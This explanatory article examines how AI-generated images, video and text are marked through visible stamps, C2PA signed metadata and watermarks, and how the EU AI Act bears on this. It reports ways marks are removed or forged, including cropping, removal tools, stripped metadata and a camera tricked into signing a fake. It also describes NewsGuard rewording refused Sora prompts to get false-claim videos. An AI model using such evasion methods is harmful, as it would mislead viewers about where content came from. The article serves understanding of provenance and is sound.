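# Whether generative models should sign or label their outputs: provenance metadata, watermarks, visible disclosure and the EU AI Act

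## What a mark on AI output is and what it can tell you

Marking AI output means adding information to a machine-made image, recording or text so that people or software can later recognise where it came from. The mark may be a visible caption, a signed record stored in the file, or a pattern in the pixels or words that only software can detect. Several large AI companies now mark what their models produce. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generators in the EU to do so, with some exceptions.

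Two fakes from the first weekend of January 2026 show the kind of AI output that could be marked. On 3 January US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and within 20 minutes of President Trump's announcement a man in Spain posted on X what looked like a news photograph of the arrest. He had made it with Nano Banana Pro, an image generator in Google's Gemini, from a two-sentence prompt that asked for a grainy photo, according to The Star's *'Never expected this': Creator of viral AI Maduro image comes forward* (2026), an AFP interview with the man. His account had fewer than 100 followers, but the picture drew millions of views.

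Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, describes a post in which a supposed software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery company of cheating its customers. The 586-word post, which a language model probably wrote, came from a new account named Trowaway_whistleblow and collected nearly 90,000 upvotes in four days.

### The kinds of mark

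A visible label is a mark that a person can see or hear without a tool. The Maduro picture left the generator with a Gemini sign on it, which its maker cropped out before posting. On the Reddit post, the label would be a line such as "written with AI" above the text, which the poster could delete just as easily.

Metadata is information stored in a file beside the content. Signed metadata adds a cryptographic signature that lets software confirm who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The main open standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Such a record on the Maduro picture could name the company, the tool and the time of creation, but a screenshot would not include it. The Reddit post had nowhere to store one. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), the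 EU's voluntary code for companies subject to the AI Act, distinguishes "containerised text", such as a PDF or a Word document, which can hold metadata, from "free-form text", the bare characters in a chat or on a web page, which cannot.

A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, sound samples or choice of words. The Code defines it as a mark that people cannot perceive and that software can still recover after someone has altered the content. News agencies found Google's watermark, SynthID, in the Maduro picture even though the visible sign was gone. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices, which a detector can find only with the right key, a secret value that determines the pattern. Bontcheva and colleagues treat any text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words, about 150 words of English) as too short to watermark with even basic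 reliability. The Reddit post, at 586 words, was long enough to carry one.

Fingerprinting and logging match content against stored records. They add nothing to the content, so they are not marks in the strict sense. A fingerprint condenses an image or a recording into a short descriptor that software can look up even after the content is edited. A log keeps the output itself, usually text, word for word. The Reddit post could have been traced this way only if the company whose model wrote it had kept a copy and let others search for it.

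The Verge had no mark or log to check, so it guessed from style. A post-hoc classifier automates this by looking for features typical of AI output rather than for a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives as examples frequent use of the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". The Verge tried eight tools on the post, five dedicated detectors and three general chatbots. Five tools judged the text to be AI-made, two judged it human and ChatGPT gave no definite answer. The Code calls this approach "forensic detection", and Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider it mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Its results can still agree with a watermark check. Euronews (2026) reported that Detesia, a German deepfake-detection company, used its own models and found "substantial evidence" of AI in the Maduro picture, and that Gemini's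 checker found SynthID in it.

### Four questions people ask of a mark

Someone who checks a picture or text for a mark may want to know whether AI was involved, which system was used, who used it, or whether the content is true. A mark is good evidence on only one of these questions.

A mark can show that AI was involved, but not necessarily whether it created the work or edited it. Gemini's check of the Maduro picture found that Google AI had "generated or edited" most or all of it, which leaves open whether there was a real photograph underneath. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledges that its text watermark can't distinguish a passage Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are someone else's. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, there may be too few changes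 for a detector to find anything.

Sometimes a mark also identifies the system. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a sample result for software developers in which an image's metadata gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second. A watermark usually holds less information. Anthropic can test a text only for its own key, so its detector can suggest that Claude helped produce the text but cannot identify text from other companies' models.

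By design, these marks mostly don't identify who used the system. OpenAI keeps the user, the organisation and the prompt out of its marks, and Anthropic's text watermark holds no information about the user. The core C2PA standard does not cover personal identity, though extensions allow people to add it. The maker of the Maduro picture became known because he came forward and talked to AFP.

No mark can show whether content is true. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, explained in one article that the picture was fake and that US forces really had seized Maduro. The Reddit hoax would have been just as much a hoax if its author had typed every word. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Bontcheva and colleagues likewise write that a label is meant to disclose artificial origin, not to inform people about trustworthiness.

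### Finding a mark and finding none

A detector can report a watermark that isn't there or miss one that is. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 letters in Spanish, of which 100 carry one company's watermark and 900 do not. The false-positive rate is the share of the 900 that the detector wrongly reports as marked. The true-positive rate is the share of the 100 that it correctly reports as marked. OpenAI reports that with the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector for its text watermark found 69.0% of marked Spanish texts. At those rates the newspaper would get 78 reports of a watermark, 69 right and 9 wrong, and would miss 31 marked letters. In Romanian, the weakest of the 24 languages OpenAI tested, the true-positive rate was 42.2% before the company strengthened the watermark.

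A positive result is therefore much stronger evidence than a negative one. At the Spanish rates, a positive result multiplies the odds that a letter carries the watermark by 69, while a negative result only cuts them to about a third of what they were. The chance that a flagged letter is marked also depends on how common marked letters are. If only 10 of the 1,000 letters had the watermark, the detector would flag about 7 of them and about 10 unmarked ones.

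That arithmetic concerns a single watermark. Readers usually want to know whether any AI produced the text, and a negative result is even weaker evidence on that question, because the text may come from a generator that marks nothing or from one whose key the detector lacks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists other reasons AI output may have no detectable mark: the model was older, the passage was very short, or someone heavily paraphrased the text, converted the file or took a screenshot of it.

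Copies of the same picture can also give different results. The European Broadcasting Union's fact-check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes a version of the arrest picture that looked like a photograph of a television screen, which made detection harder. SynthID was detected in a clearer copy, but only in small areas of it. When a file carries two marks, one may survive without the other. In OpenAI's sample result, the checker finds the metadata but not the watermark.

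C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media that lacks Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge an item purely on their absence.

A positive result can also mislead, because someone could forge a mark by copying it onto content that no AI touched. Under the Code, companies should test their marks against such attacks. Anthropic calls a detected mark a signal that is "not fully conclusive", but it is still much better evidence than the absence of a mark.

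### Reasons given for marking

Most official accounts of why AI output should be marked put deception first. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, misinformation and manipulation at scale among the risks that the AI Act's transparency rules should reduce. The premise is that people can no longer tell by looking whether AI made a picture. If they know that it did, they can decide for themselves how much to rely on the picture.

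The Commission's list also includes fraud, and the Reddit affair involved some. Casey Newton's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, in Platformer, describes how the supposed whistleblower tried to back up the post with AI-generated evidence. According to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), this included a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge and fake internal documents. If a forged badge carries a mark that survives, the person who receives it can check for that mark.

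A wider argument concerns trust in public information. Semafor's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* reports that some news outlets lent the Reddit allegations credibility before other journalists exposed them. Each such episode makes people less willing to believe the press's honest work. Supporters of provenance standards also want to protect genuine material. A photographer or news organisation can attach Content Credentials to a real picture so that readers can confirm where it came from.

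AI developers have their own reason to watermark output. They train language models on text from the web, and more and more of that text comes from language models. Models trained on it may inherit one another's errors and lose the variety of human writing. A watermark would at least let a developer filter out its own output. But Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Transparency as Architecture* that a model deliberately trained on watermarked synthetic data may learn the watermark as if it were a feature of the subject matter.

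### Reasons given against it

Marking covers only the tools whose makers comply, so a forger can choose a generator that leaves no mark. When OpenAI added Content Credentials and SynthID to its images, The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* pointed out that the measures would not apply to pictures from anyone else's tools.

Critics also argue that marks can mislead. If people get used to labels on AI content, they may take everything without one for genuine. They may also read "made with AI" as "false", and conclude from a labelled picture of Maduro's arrest that there was no arrest. A hidden mark also helps only if somebody looks for it. In March 2026 several Taiwanese news outlets ran an AI-made picture of Maduro in a prison cell, two months after a Colombian fact-checker had exposed it. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, ran the picture through the SynthID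 detector and found the watermark.

Watermarks can also stigmatize honest users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate a release drafted by a person could leave an AI signature on it. According to Anthropic, light proofreading leaves little trace of the watermark, but translation leaves a full one. A detector could therefore give much the same result for someone who had Claude translate their own writing as for someone who had Claude write the whole text.

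The privacy objection applies mainly to metadata and logs. A record of who made a file and when can help an editor but endanger a source. In C2PA's example, a human rights defender films police violence, and the organisation that receives the footage removes the defender's details from the record. With logging, a company keeps what its users generate. Even checking for a mark can mean uploading a private document to the company that runs the detector, so Bontcheva and colleagues say the company must delete the content immediately afterwards.

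### Who is involved

Several parties handle a piece of AI output. The provider, the AI Act's term for the company that builds the generator, can add a watermark or signed metadata when the generator creates the output. The publisher puts the output before an audience and can add a visible label. The Act's nearest term for a publisher is deployer, which covers anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A platform carries the content and may keep, strip or display the marks. The European Commission does not count a platform that merely passes on other people's content as a deployer, but it strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks.

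The viewer comes last and depends on the other three, which for the Maduro picture were Google, the man in Spain and X. Because the visible sign had been cropped away, a viewer had to know that Gemini could check for SynthID. Some asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which in some cases told them the picture was authentic.

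## Visible signatures stamped by the generator: DALL·E 2, Sora and Gemini

The Gemini sign that the man in Spain cropped off his Maduro picture was a visible mark that the generator stamps onto an image or video before the user receives it. OpenAI and Google have both stamped their output this way, and both now largely let users choose whether to keep the mark. Many users don't want a company's logo on their pictures, and anyone who plans to deceive can remove it.

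### DALL·E 2's coloured squares

OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group of trusted users, then opened it more widely as a beta in July 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. Each image had a row of five small coloured squares in the lower right corner. The squares contained no words, and their purpose was not obvious. Someone on the waiting list asked in *So many questions about DALL-E 2*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, whether they were "some sort of watermark" and whether the colours had any significance.

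OpenAI allowed users to remove the squares, answering "Yes" to "Can I remove the watermark?" in its *DALL·E* FAQ. But it did not allow them to hide AI's role in making the picture, as Guiding Tech's *How to Save Dall-E 2 Images Without Watermark* explains. An author could therefore put a clean DALL·E 2 image on a book cover and credit the tool on an inside page. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, OpenAI cited its publication policy as evidence that it had long supported appropriate disclosure.

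Under this arrangement, the generator signed pictures by default, and the publisher had to tell the audience that a picture was AI-generated. Once the publisher had removed the squares, viewers depended on the publisher's honesty.

### Sora's moving mark

OpenAI released its first Sora video generator to the public in December 2024. The company's *Sora is here* listed "visible watermarks by default" among the safeguards, but Digital Camera World's *OpenAI admits Sora video generator “struggles* reported that OpenAI had removed the visible mark from downloads after feedback from artists.

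The mark returned in a stronger form with Sora 2, which OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025. A TikTok-like app launched with it let users put themselves and consenting friends into realistic short videos. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark". The *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, specified a moving mark on videos downloaded from the app or sora.com. It did not promise one for videos made through the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products.

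The day after the launch, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company might omit the mark for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Sora.com, according to The Verge's *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*. Around 11 October, Roboin Blog (2025) reported that the mark had disappeared from videos that Pro subscribers made from text prompts, including videos they had made earlier. OpenAI had not announced the change. Users without the $200-a-month Pro plan could still download only marked videos, according to *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

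OpenAI kept tighter rules for videos of people. Sora let users create a "character" from their own face and voice, and published videos with a character always had a mark. OpenAI told users that Pro subscribers could download an unmarked video only if the sole character in it was their own. By 23 March 2026, the company no longer promised a visible mark on every output. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that "many outputs" had moving marks with the creator's name, and that videos made from uploaded photos of people would always have one when shared.

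The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API.

### What happened to marked Sora videos

404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that tools for erasing the Sora mark were widespread within about a week of the app's launch. These tools let people get unmarked videos without paying for Pro.

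For *OpenAI's Sora*, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, took 20 false claims that had circulated between 24 September and 10 October 2025 and asked Sora for a video of each. They reworded refused requests up to twice. They got videos for 16 of the claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The videos carried the Sora mark, which NewsGuard noted would inform only "viewers who understand that signal".

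In January 2026 NewsGuard published a second test, of whether chatbots could recognise Sora videos after the mark was removed. The analysts made 20 videos based on false claims and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each. The questions were whether the video was real and whether AI had generated it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. NewsGuard reported that Grok failed to identify the video as AI-made in 38 of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. One video appeared to show a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old child. ChatGPT and Gemini described the invented arrest as consistent with news reports or confirmed by them.

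NewsGuard found that the chatbots "overwhelmingly failed" to detect the fakes unless the videos were watermarked, according to a summary quoted in beSpacific's *AI Fools Itself*. Someone who asked a chatbot about an unmarked clip would therefore probably have got a wrong answer, though the test used only 20 videos and did not measure how often human viewers would have been fooled. OpenAI had internal search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, but ChatGPT failed on OpenAI's own videos almost as often as Grok did.

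### Gemini's sparkle

Google began with hidden marks and added visible ones later. When it brought image editing to the Gemini app in 2025, it was only "experimenting" with a visible mark on Gemini's images, according to its post *Upload and edit your images directly in the Gemini app*. That June, it started stamping videos from its Veo 3 model in the lower right corner. Business Today's *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon* (2025) called that mark "very subtle and easy to miss". The mark on images became a small sparkle, the Gemini logo, also in the lower right corner.

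As with Sora, subscribers to the most expensive plan were exempt from the visible mark. In Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, the mark appeared on videos by Pro subscribers but not on those by Ultra subscribers, who paid $249.99 a month, according to Google's *Flow Help Centre*. Google extended the exemption to images in November 2025, when it released Nano Banana Pro, according to PhoneArena's *Google upgrades their image creation with Nano Banana Pro*. A user in *Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that using a paid API key in AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, also produced images without the sparkle.

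On 14 August 2026 Google made the visible mark optional for users of Gemini and Flow. The setting covers images, videos and songs, "except in countries where it's required by law to keep them", as Google vice president Josh Woodward put it (quoted in Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI-generated media*, 2026). In Flow, Google applies the mark automatically for residents of India, South Korea and Vietnam. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that Woodward described the change as a balance between "creative control and safety" and said the invisible marks stay in the file either way.

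The change brought Gemini closer to ChatGPT, as TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* observed. OpenAI now puts hidden marks in its images and adds a visible one only if the user asks for it in the prompt.

### Designing a stamped mark

The position of a mark largely determines how easily someone can crop it out. Companies favour a corner because the subject of a picture is rarely there, but this also means a forger loses little by cropping it. Removing a mark that fits within the bottom 5% of an image leaves the other 95% intact. A mark across the middle would survive any crop that kept the subject. Stock-photo agencies mark their previews this way to make them unusable until the customer pays. Google could hardly do the same with Gemini, whose users expect to use the picture straight away.

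Size involves a similar compromise. A large mark spoils more of the picture, while a small one can be too small to notice on a phone. If an app shrinks a 1,000-pixel-wide image to a 150-pixel thumbnail, a 50-pixel logo becomes 7.5 pixels wide, and most people will scroll past without seeing it.

In a video, the mark can move. A single crop can remove a fixed corner mark from a whole clip. If the mark appears first at the left edge, then at the right and then near the bottom, a crop that avoids every position cuts away much more of the scene. Movement also makes the mark easier to notice, but it distracts from the video. It protects mainly against cropping, and the removal tools that appeared in Sora's first week worked on its moving mark.

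Companies also have to decide what the mark should show. A logo is compact and needs no translation, but it informs only people who recognise it. DALL·E 2's squares puzzled even someone who was waiting to use the product. The words "AI-generated" would be clearer to anyone who reads English, but they take up more room and don't advertise the company. Sora's later marks added the creator's name, which helps viewers see which account a video came from when they find it far from the original post. But this also puts the name on every copy, including copies the creator never meant to circulate.

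Even if nobody minds how a visible mark looks, it can interfere with later work on the image. Film-makers often generate a still image, then feed it to a video model as the first frame. The user in *Regression* complained that Flow treated the sparkle as an object in the scene, so it stayed, moved or became distorted from frame to frame. The hidden watermark had not caused this problem. One solution would be to stamp only the finished video on export, but a generator cannot always detect whether a picture is a finished work or material for another tool.

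### Why companies sell unmarked output

Some customers will pay for output without a stamp, and leaving the stamp out costs a company almost nothing. An advertising agency can't easily give a client a video with a Sora logo drifting across it, though someone making a joke for friends may not care. A company can therefore charge professionals more without building them a different model, by stamping the output of its cheaper plans and exempting the expensive one. The stamped copies also advertise the product wherever people share them. Makers of other software have long done the same with trial versions that stamp every page or video.

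Google introduced its visible mark to "help people identify AI-generated content", but a person's subscription has little to do with whether their video will mislead anyone. An Ultra subscriber who made the Maduro picture would have had no visible mark to crop out. The fee may have deterred some casual pranksters, but it would hardly stop a political campaign or a fraudster who expected to earn thousands.

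Selling an exemption from the mark also changes how customers see it. In March 2026 some Ultra subscribers complained that the mark had appeared on their videos, according to PiunikaWeb's *Google One AI Ultra users report Veo watermark appearing on videos* (2026). An expert on a support forum blamed a migration between Google's systems, during which the software could fail to recognise an Ultra account and apply the Pro rules. These customers saw a transparency measure as a billing fault. When Google made the mark optional five months later, Woodward announced the change as a "papercut fixed", meaning a small annoyance removed.

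### Signing by default or leaving it to the publisher

A stamp reaches people who would never think to check a file, and it stays with a video when other people repost it. Suppose someone posts a Sora clip of a bear in a supermarket with the caption "made with AI", and a second person downloads it and posts it elsewhere without the caption. The second audience still sees the stamp unless somebody has removed it. Many people who spread a fake believe it is real and have no reason to alter it.

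Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, and Rachel Tobac, a security specialist, told 404 Media that visible marks are worth keeping even though they are easy to remove. They regard such marks as the "bare minimum". Farid nevertheless expected someone to release a comparable model without such safeguards before long.

The case for leaving the label to the publisher is that most AI pictures deceive nobody, such as a teacher's drawing for a worksheet or a designer's rough sketch for a client. The generator's developer can't know where a picture will appear, whereas the publisher knows the audience and can write a caption that explains what AI did. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* asks creators to work out whether the law or a platform's rules require a visible mark. Microsoft also makes a visible mark optional in Microsoft 365. Stamping every picture may help forgers,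 because millions of people with nothing to hide would then want removal tools, which forgers could also use.

Gemini adds its sparkle unless the user turns it off, while ChatGPT adds a mark only if the user asks for one. A determined forger can get around either system by erasing the stamp or leaving out the caption. The choice of system matters more for people who would never bother to remove a mark, and for everyone who later sees copies of what they made. Since most people leave settings alone, the default probably decides whether their outputs are marked.

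A company could also base the default on what the image or video shows. A cartoon for a worksheet gains little from a stamp, but a realistic video of an identifiable person can do serious harm if people believe it is real. OpenAI came close to this with its Sora rules, which required a mark on shared videos made from photos of people even when it had dropped the mark elsewhere. Such a rule would need exceptions, such as for a film studio that has an actor's consent.

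## Signed metadata: Content Credentials and what platforms do with them

Metadata avoids most of the objections to visible stamps, because nobody sees it unless they open it. It doesn't spoil the picture or confuse a video model, and it can hold much more information than a logo. But anyone can edit an ordinary metadata field, so a forger could add the name of a Canon camera to a generated picture's file in a few seconds. Content Credentials use a signature to guard against this. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies began the standard in 2021, and the EU's Code now calls for companies that build generators to use signed metadata of this kind.

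### How a picture gets its record

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a lighthouse, OpenAI's software writes a short list of statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions, before delivering the file. One assertion records that a tool created the picture, and a "digital source type" field identifies that tool as AI. The wording comes from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry.

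The software then ties these statements to the picture with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file of any size. A common version, SHA-256, is 256 bits long and usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. The standard's term for this tie is "hard binding".

The software then lists the assertions, with a hash for each, in a summary called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that only OpenAI holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key produced the signature. A certificate from an outside authority links the public key to OpenAI's name. It is the same type of certificate that websites use, because C2PA (2025) preferred established technology to inventing its own. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest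 (the technical name for a Content Credential), which the software embeds in the file.

When someone opens the lighthouse file in a program that reads Content Credentials, the program recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one. It uses the public key to check the signature. Then it looks for the authority behind the certificate on a trust list, such as the one C2PA manages. This last check matters because anyone can make a certificate with the name "OpenAI" on it. A signature made with that certificate would be mathematically valid, but the authority behind it wouldn't be on any trust list.

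Suppose someone changes one pixel of the lighthouse to the next shade of grey, using a program that does not support the standard. On average, half of the 256 bits in the hash will change. Similarly, adding a full stop to "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its SHA-256 hash from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. The viewer's program would detect that the picture and record no longer match, but it could not determine whether someone had changed one pixel or painted a sinking ship into the foreground.

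The prankster could put the new hash into the record, but then the signature would fail, and making a valid one requires OpenAI's private key. Deleting the whole record is much easier. The system can't detect the deletion by itself, because the file would look like any of the billions that never had a record.

An honest edit adds to the history. If the owner crops the lighthouse in a program that supports the standard, the program first checks OpenAI's manifest and records the result. On export, it adds a second manifest that lists the crop, contains a hash of the cropped picture and is signed with the program's own certificate. OpenAI's manifest stays in the file as the history of an "ingredient". C2PA explains that a later viewer can't recheck OpenAI's hash, because it belongs to the uncropped picture, which is no longer in the file. The viewer has to rely on the editing program's earlier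 check. The history may also skip steps. C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and may require an online service.

### A valid signature on a false record

If a file passes every check, a company on the trust list signed its record, and neither the record nor the picture has changed since. The checks don't show whether the record was true when the company signed it. This seldom causes trouble with AI generators, since OpenAI, for example, has little reason to pass off a real photograph as its own output. A forger would have much more use for a signed statement that a camera took the picture.

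On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, a feature aimed mainly at media organisations. Within about a week Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a way to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. Horshack moved a memory card with a picture from another camera into the Z6 III, then used the multiple exposure mode to overlay that picture on a new shot, which was black because he took it with the lens cap on. The camera signed the combination as its own photograph, and the result passed the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the C2PA standard.

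Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. In the following weeks, Horshack had Gemini generate an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format and got his camera to sign it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The hash matched and the signature was genuine. The cryptography had worked throughout, but the camera's software had signed without checking that every frame came from its own sensor.

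Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for the service. This also invalidated the credentials on genuine photographs by its first customers, and Nikon told them that those credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Yet the pug image still passed verification, because the available checking tools had code to look up revoked certificates but didn't run it by default. When Horshack forced the lookup, his images correctly failed. Cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could still sign new pictures. Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled.

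Researchers at ETH Zurich want to sign images inside the sensor chip, at the moment of capture, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026). That should stop Horshack's trick, because an image from a memory card never passes through the sensor. It would not by itself stop someone from photographing a fake on a very good screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for that by using 3D information to verify that the camera photographed a real subject and not a flat display.

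### Whether the record reaches viewers

Most people see pictures and videos on social media, so even a perfect provenance record is of little use to them if the platform removes it. In October 2025, reporters tested whether platforms keep the record for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*. They made a video with Sora, confirmed that its Content Credentials included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings.

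All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open, which said "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. Google, which owns YouTube, sits on C2PA's steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft, whose platforms showed nothing. One clip isn't enough to measure how often a platform fails, but an accident is unlikely when all eight failed. The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers didn't add Content Credentials at all.

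In a larger test the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

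In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, and was the only one of the five that had not improved since October. The share of all AI content that gets a label is presumably lower, because the test used generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody had tried to remove the marks.

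Much of the failure arose because generators record AI origin in different ways and platforms do not read all of them. IPTC analysed the results and found that Meta's generator uses an older, unsigned metadata field, while OpenAI and Google use Content Credentials. LinkedIn read the credentials but not the older field, so it caught everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex form of the credentials that Google used, so it caught OpenAI's and Meta's output and missed Google's. Both platforms therefore recognised two of the three generators, which fits their 67% scores. Instagram apparently read only the older field. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would be an easy fix.

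After these tests, in May 2026, YouTube began to place the label directly below the player, or over the picture in short videos, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. It also began to label videos that its own systems judge to be realistic AI content, even if the creator doesn't disclose it. Creators can contest that judgement, but they can't remove the label if Content Credentials identify the video as fully AI-generated. A creator can therefore avoid a permanent label by stripping the credentials, and the video may then get no label at all. California and China have also adopted rules for platforms, so labelling will depend less on their goodwill.

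### Why the record gets lost, and how to find it again

A platform rarely serves the file that a user uploads. It makes smaller copies for phones and compresses videos to save bandwidth, and these new files lack the original's credentials unless the platform's software carries them over. Because compression changes the pixels, the original hash no longer matches, so the platform would have to add its own manifest to record the conversion, as an editing program does. Many platforms also strip metadata on purpose, since a phone photo can contain the coordinates of the owner's home.

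Users also lose credentials without meaning to, and not only by taking screenshots. The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the credentials on a video, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

Under the standard, a generator can store a second copy of the manifest in an online database and watermark the picture with a reference to it. If a platform later strips the metadata from the file, software can read the watermark and retrieve the manifest. Software can also find the manifest from a fingerprint of the picture. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls either link a soft binding, and a record that can be recovered this way is a durable Content Credential.

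A soft binding is useful because it tolerates changes, but for the same reason it gives weaker assurance than a hash. Suppose someone strips the metadata from the lighthouse picture, paints in the sinking ship and posts the result. The watermark may well survive and lead to OpenAI's record of a picture without a ship. The hash won't match, but it wouldn't match a copy that had only been compressed either. To find the change, the viewer would have to compare the two pictures by eye, which is possible only if the record contains a thumbnail. A recovered record is therefore good evidence that the picture started at OpenAI, but it gives little indication of what has happened to the picture since.

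Viewers also need a tool that can read the watermark, and such tools are still often missing or unreliable. In August 2026, as the EU and California began to require them, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

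### Signing real photographs instead

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued in a post on 31 December 2025 that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", as quoted in Engadget's *Instagram chief*. By fingerprinting he meant proof of origin in general. Under this plan, cameras would sign what they capture and viewers would treat everything else with caution, because Mosseri expects AI content to outnumber the rest.

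The best argument for signing real photographs is that a news photographer wants the mark to stay and will take trouble to keep it, while someone who posts a fake wants the AI mark gone and can usually remove it or pick a generator that adds none. Forging a camera's signature is also harder than cropping out a stamp, because the forger has to break into the signing process. Horshack managed it, but he needed two cameras and a custom-written encoder for the pug image.

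Camera makers are moving in this direction, though slowly. In May, Canon (2026) began offering a system to news organisations, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and for two camera models. *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout) reports that Sony opened its own scheme to individual photographers later in the year. Sony's scheme covers only still images, so it would not help against the kind of fake videos people made with Sora.

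Editors routinely crop news photographs, adjust the exposure and add captions. Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* identifies this as a central difficulty, because each change alters the hash. The standard can handle these edits if every program in the chain adds its own manifest. A news agency can require this in its own systems but not on social networks, and a platform that strips OpenAI's credentials from a video is likely to strip a photographer's too.

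Unsigned content poses a harder problem. Suppose cameras signed 1% of genuine photographs and no fake had a signature. A missing signature would then raise the odds that a picture was fake by only about 1%, making it practically worthless as a warning. If cameras signed 95% of genuine photographs, a missing signature would multiply those odds by 20. Viewers would have good reason to suspect unsigned pictures, but they would be wrong about the remaining 5% of genuine photographs, which would come disproportionately from people with old phones or with reasons to avoid leaving a record.

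Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, described that outcome to The Washington Post as a "potential dystopia" in which people must mistrust all video and photography until someone authenticates it. C2PA has also said it does not intend to create two tiers of media. But signing real pictures can warn people about fakes only if they start to doubt unsigned ones. Even if they don't, signing has the smaller benefit of helping a photographer or newspaper defend a particular picture against the claim that AI made it.

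Signing real photographs and marking AI output can use the same standard and software, so a platform that can display one kind of record can display the other with little extra work. According to BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*, Mosseri called labels of either kind "only part of the solution" and wanted platforms to show more about the accounts behind posts, such as their location and creation date.

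### Anonymous sources and activists

A provenance record can endanger a source even if it contains no name. If it gives the time, the place and the camera, the police may be able to work out who took the picture. The signing certificate can also help identify the photographer. Nikon loaded its certificates onto the cameras of registered customers. If a camera signs all its pictures with the same certificate, anyone can match an anonymous protest picture to holiday pictures on a public account.

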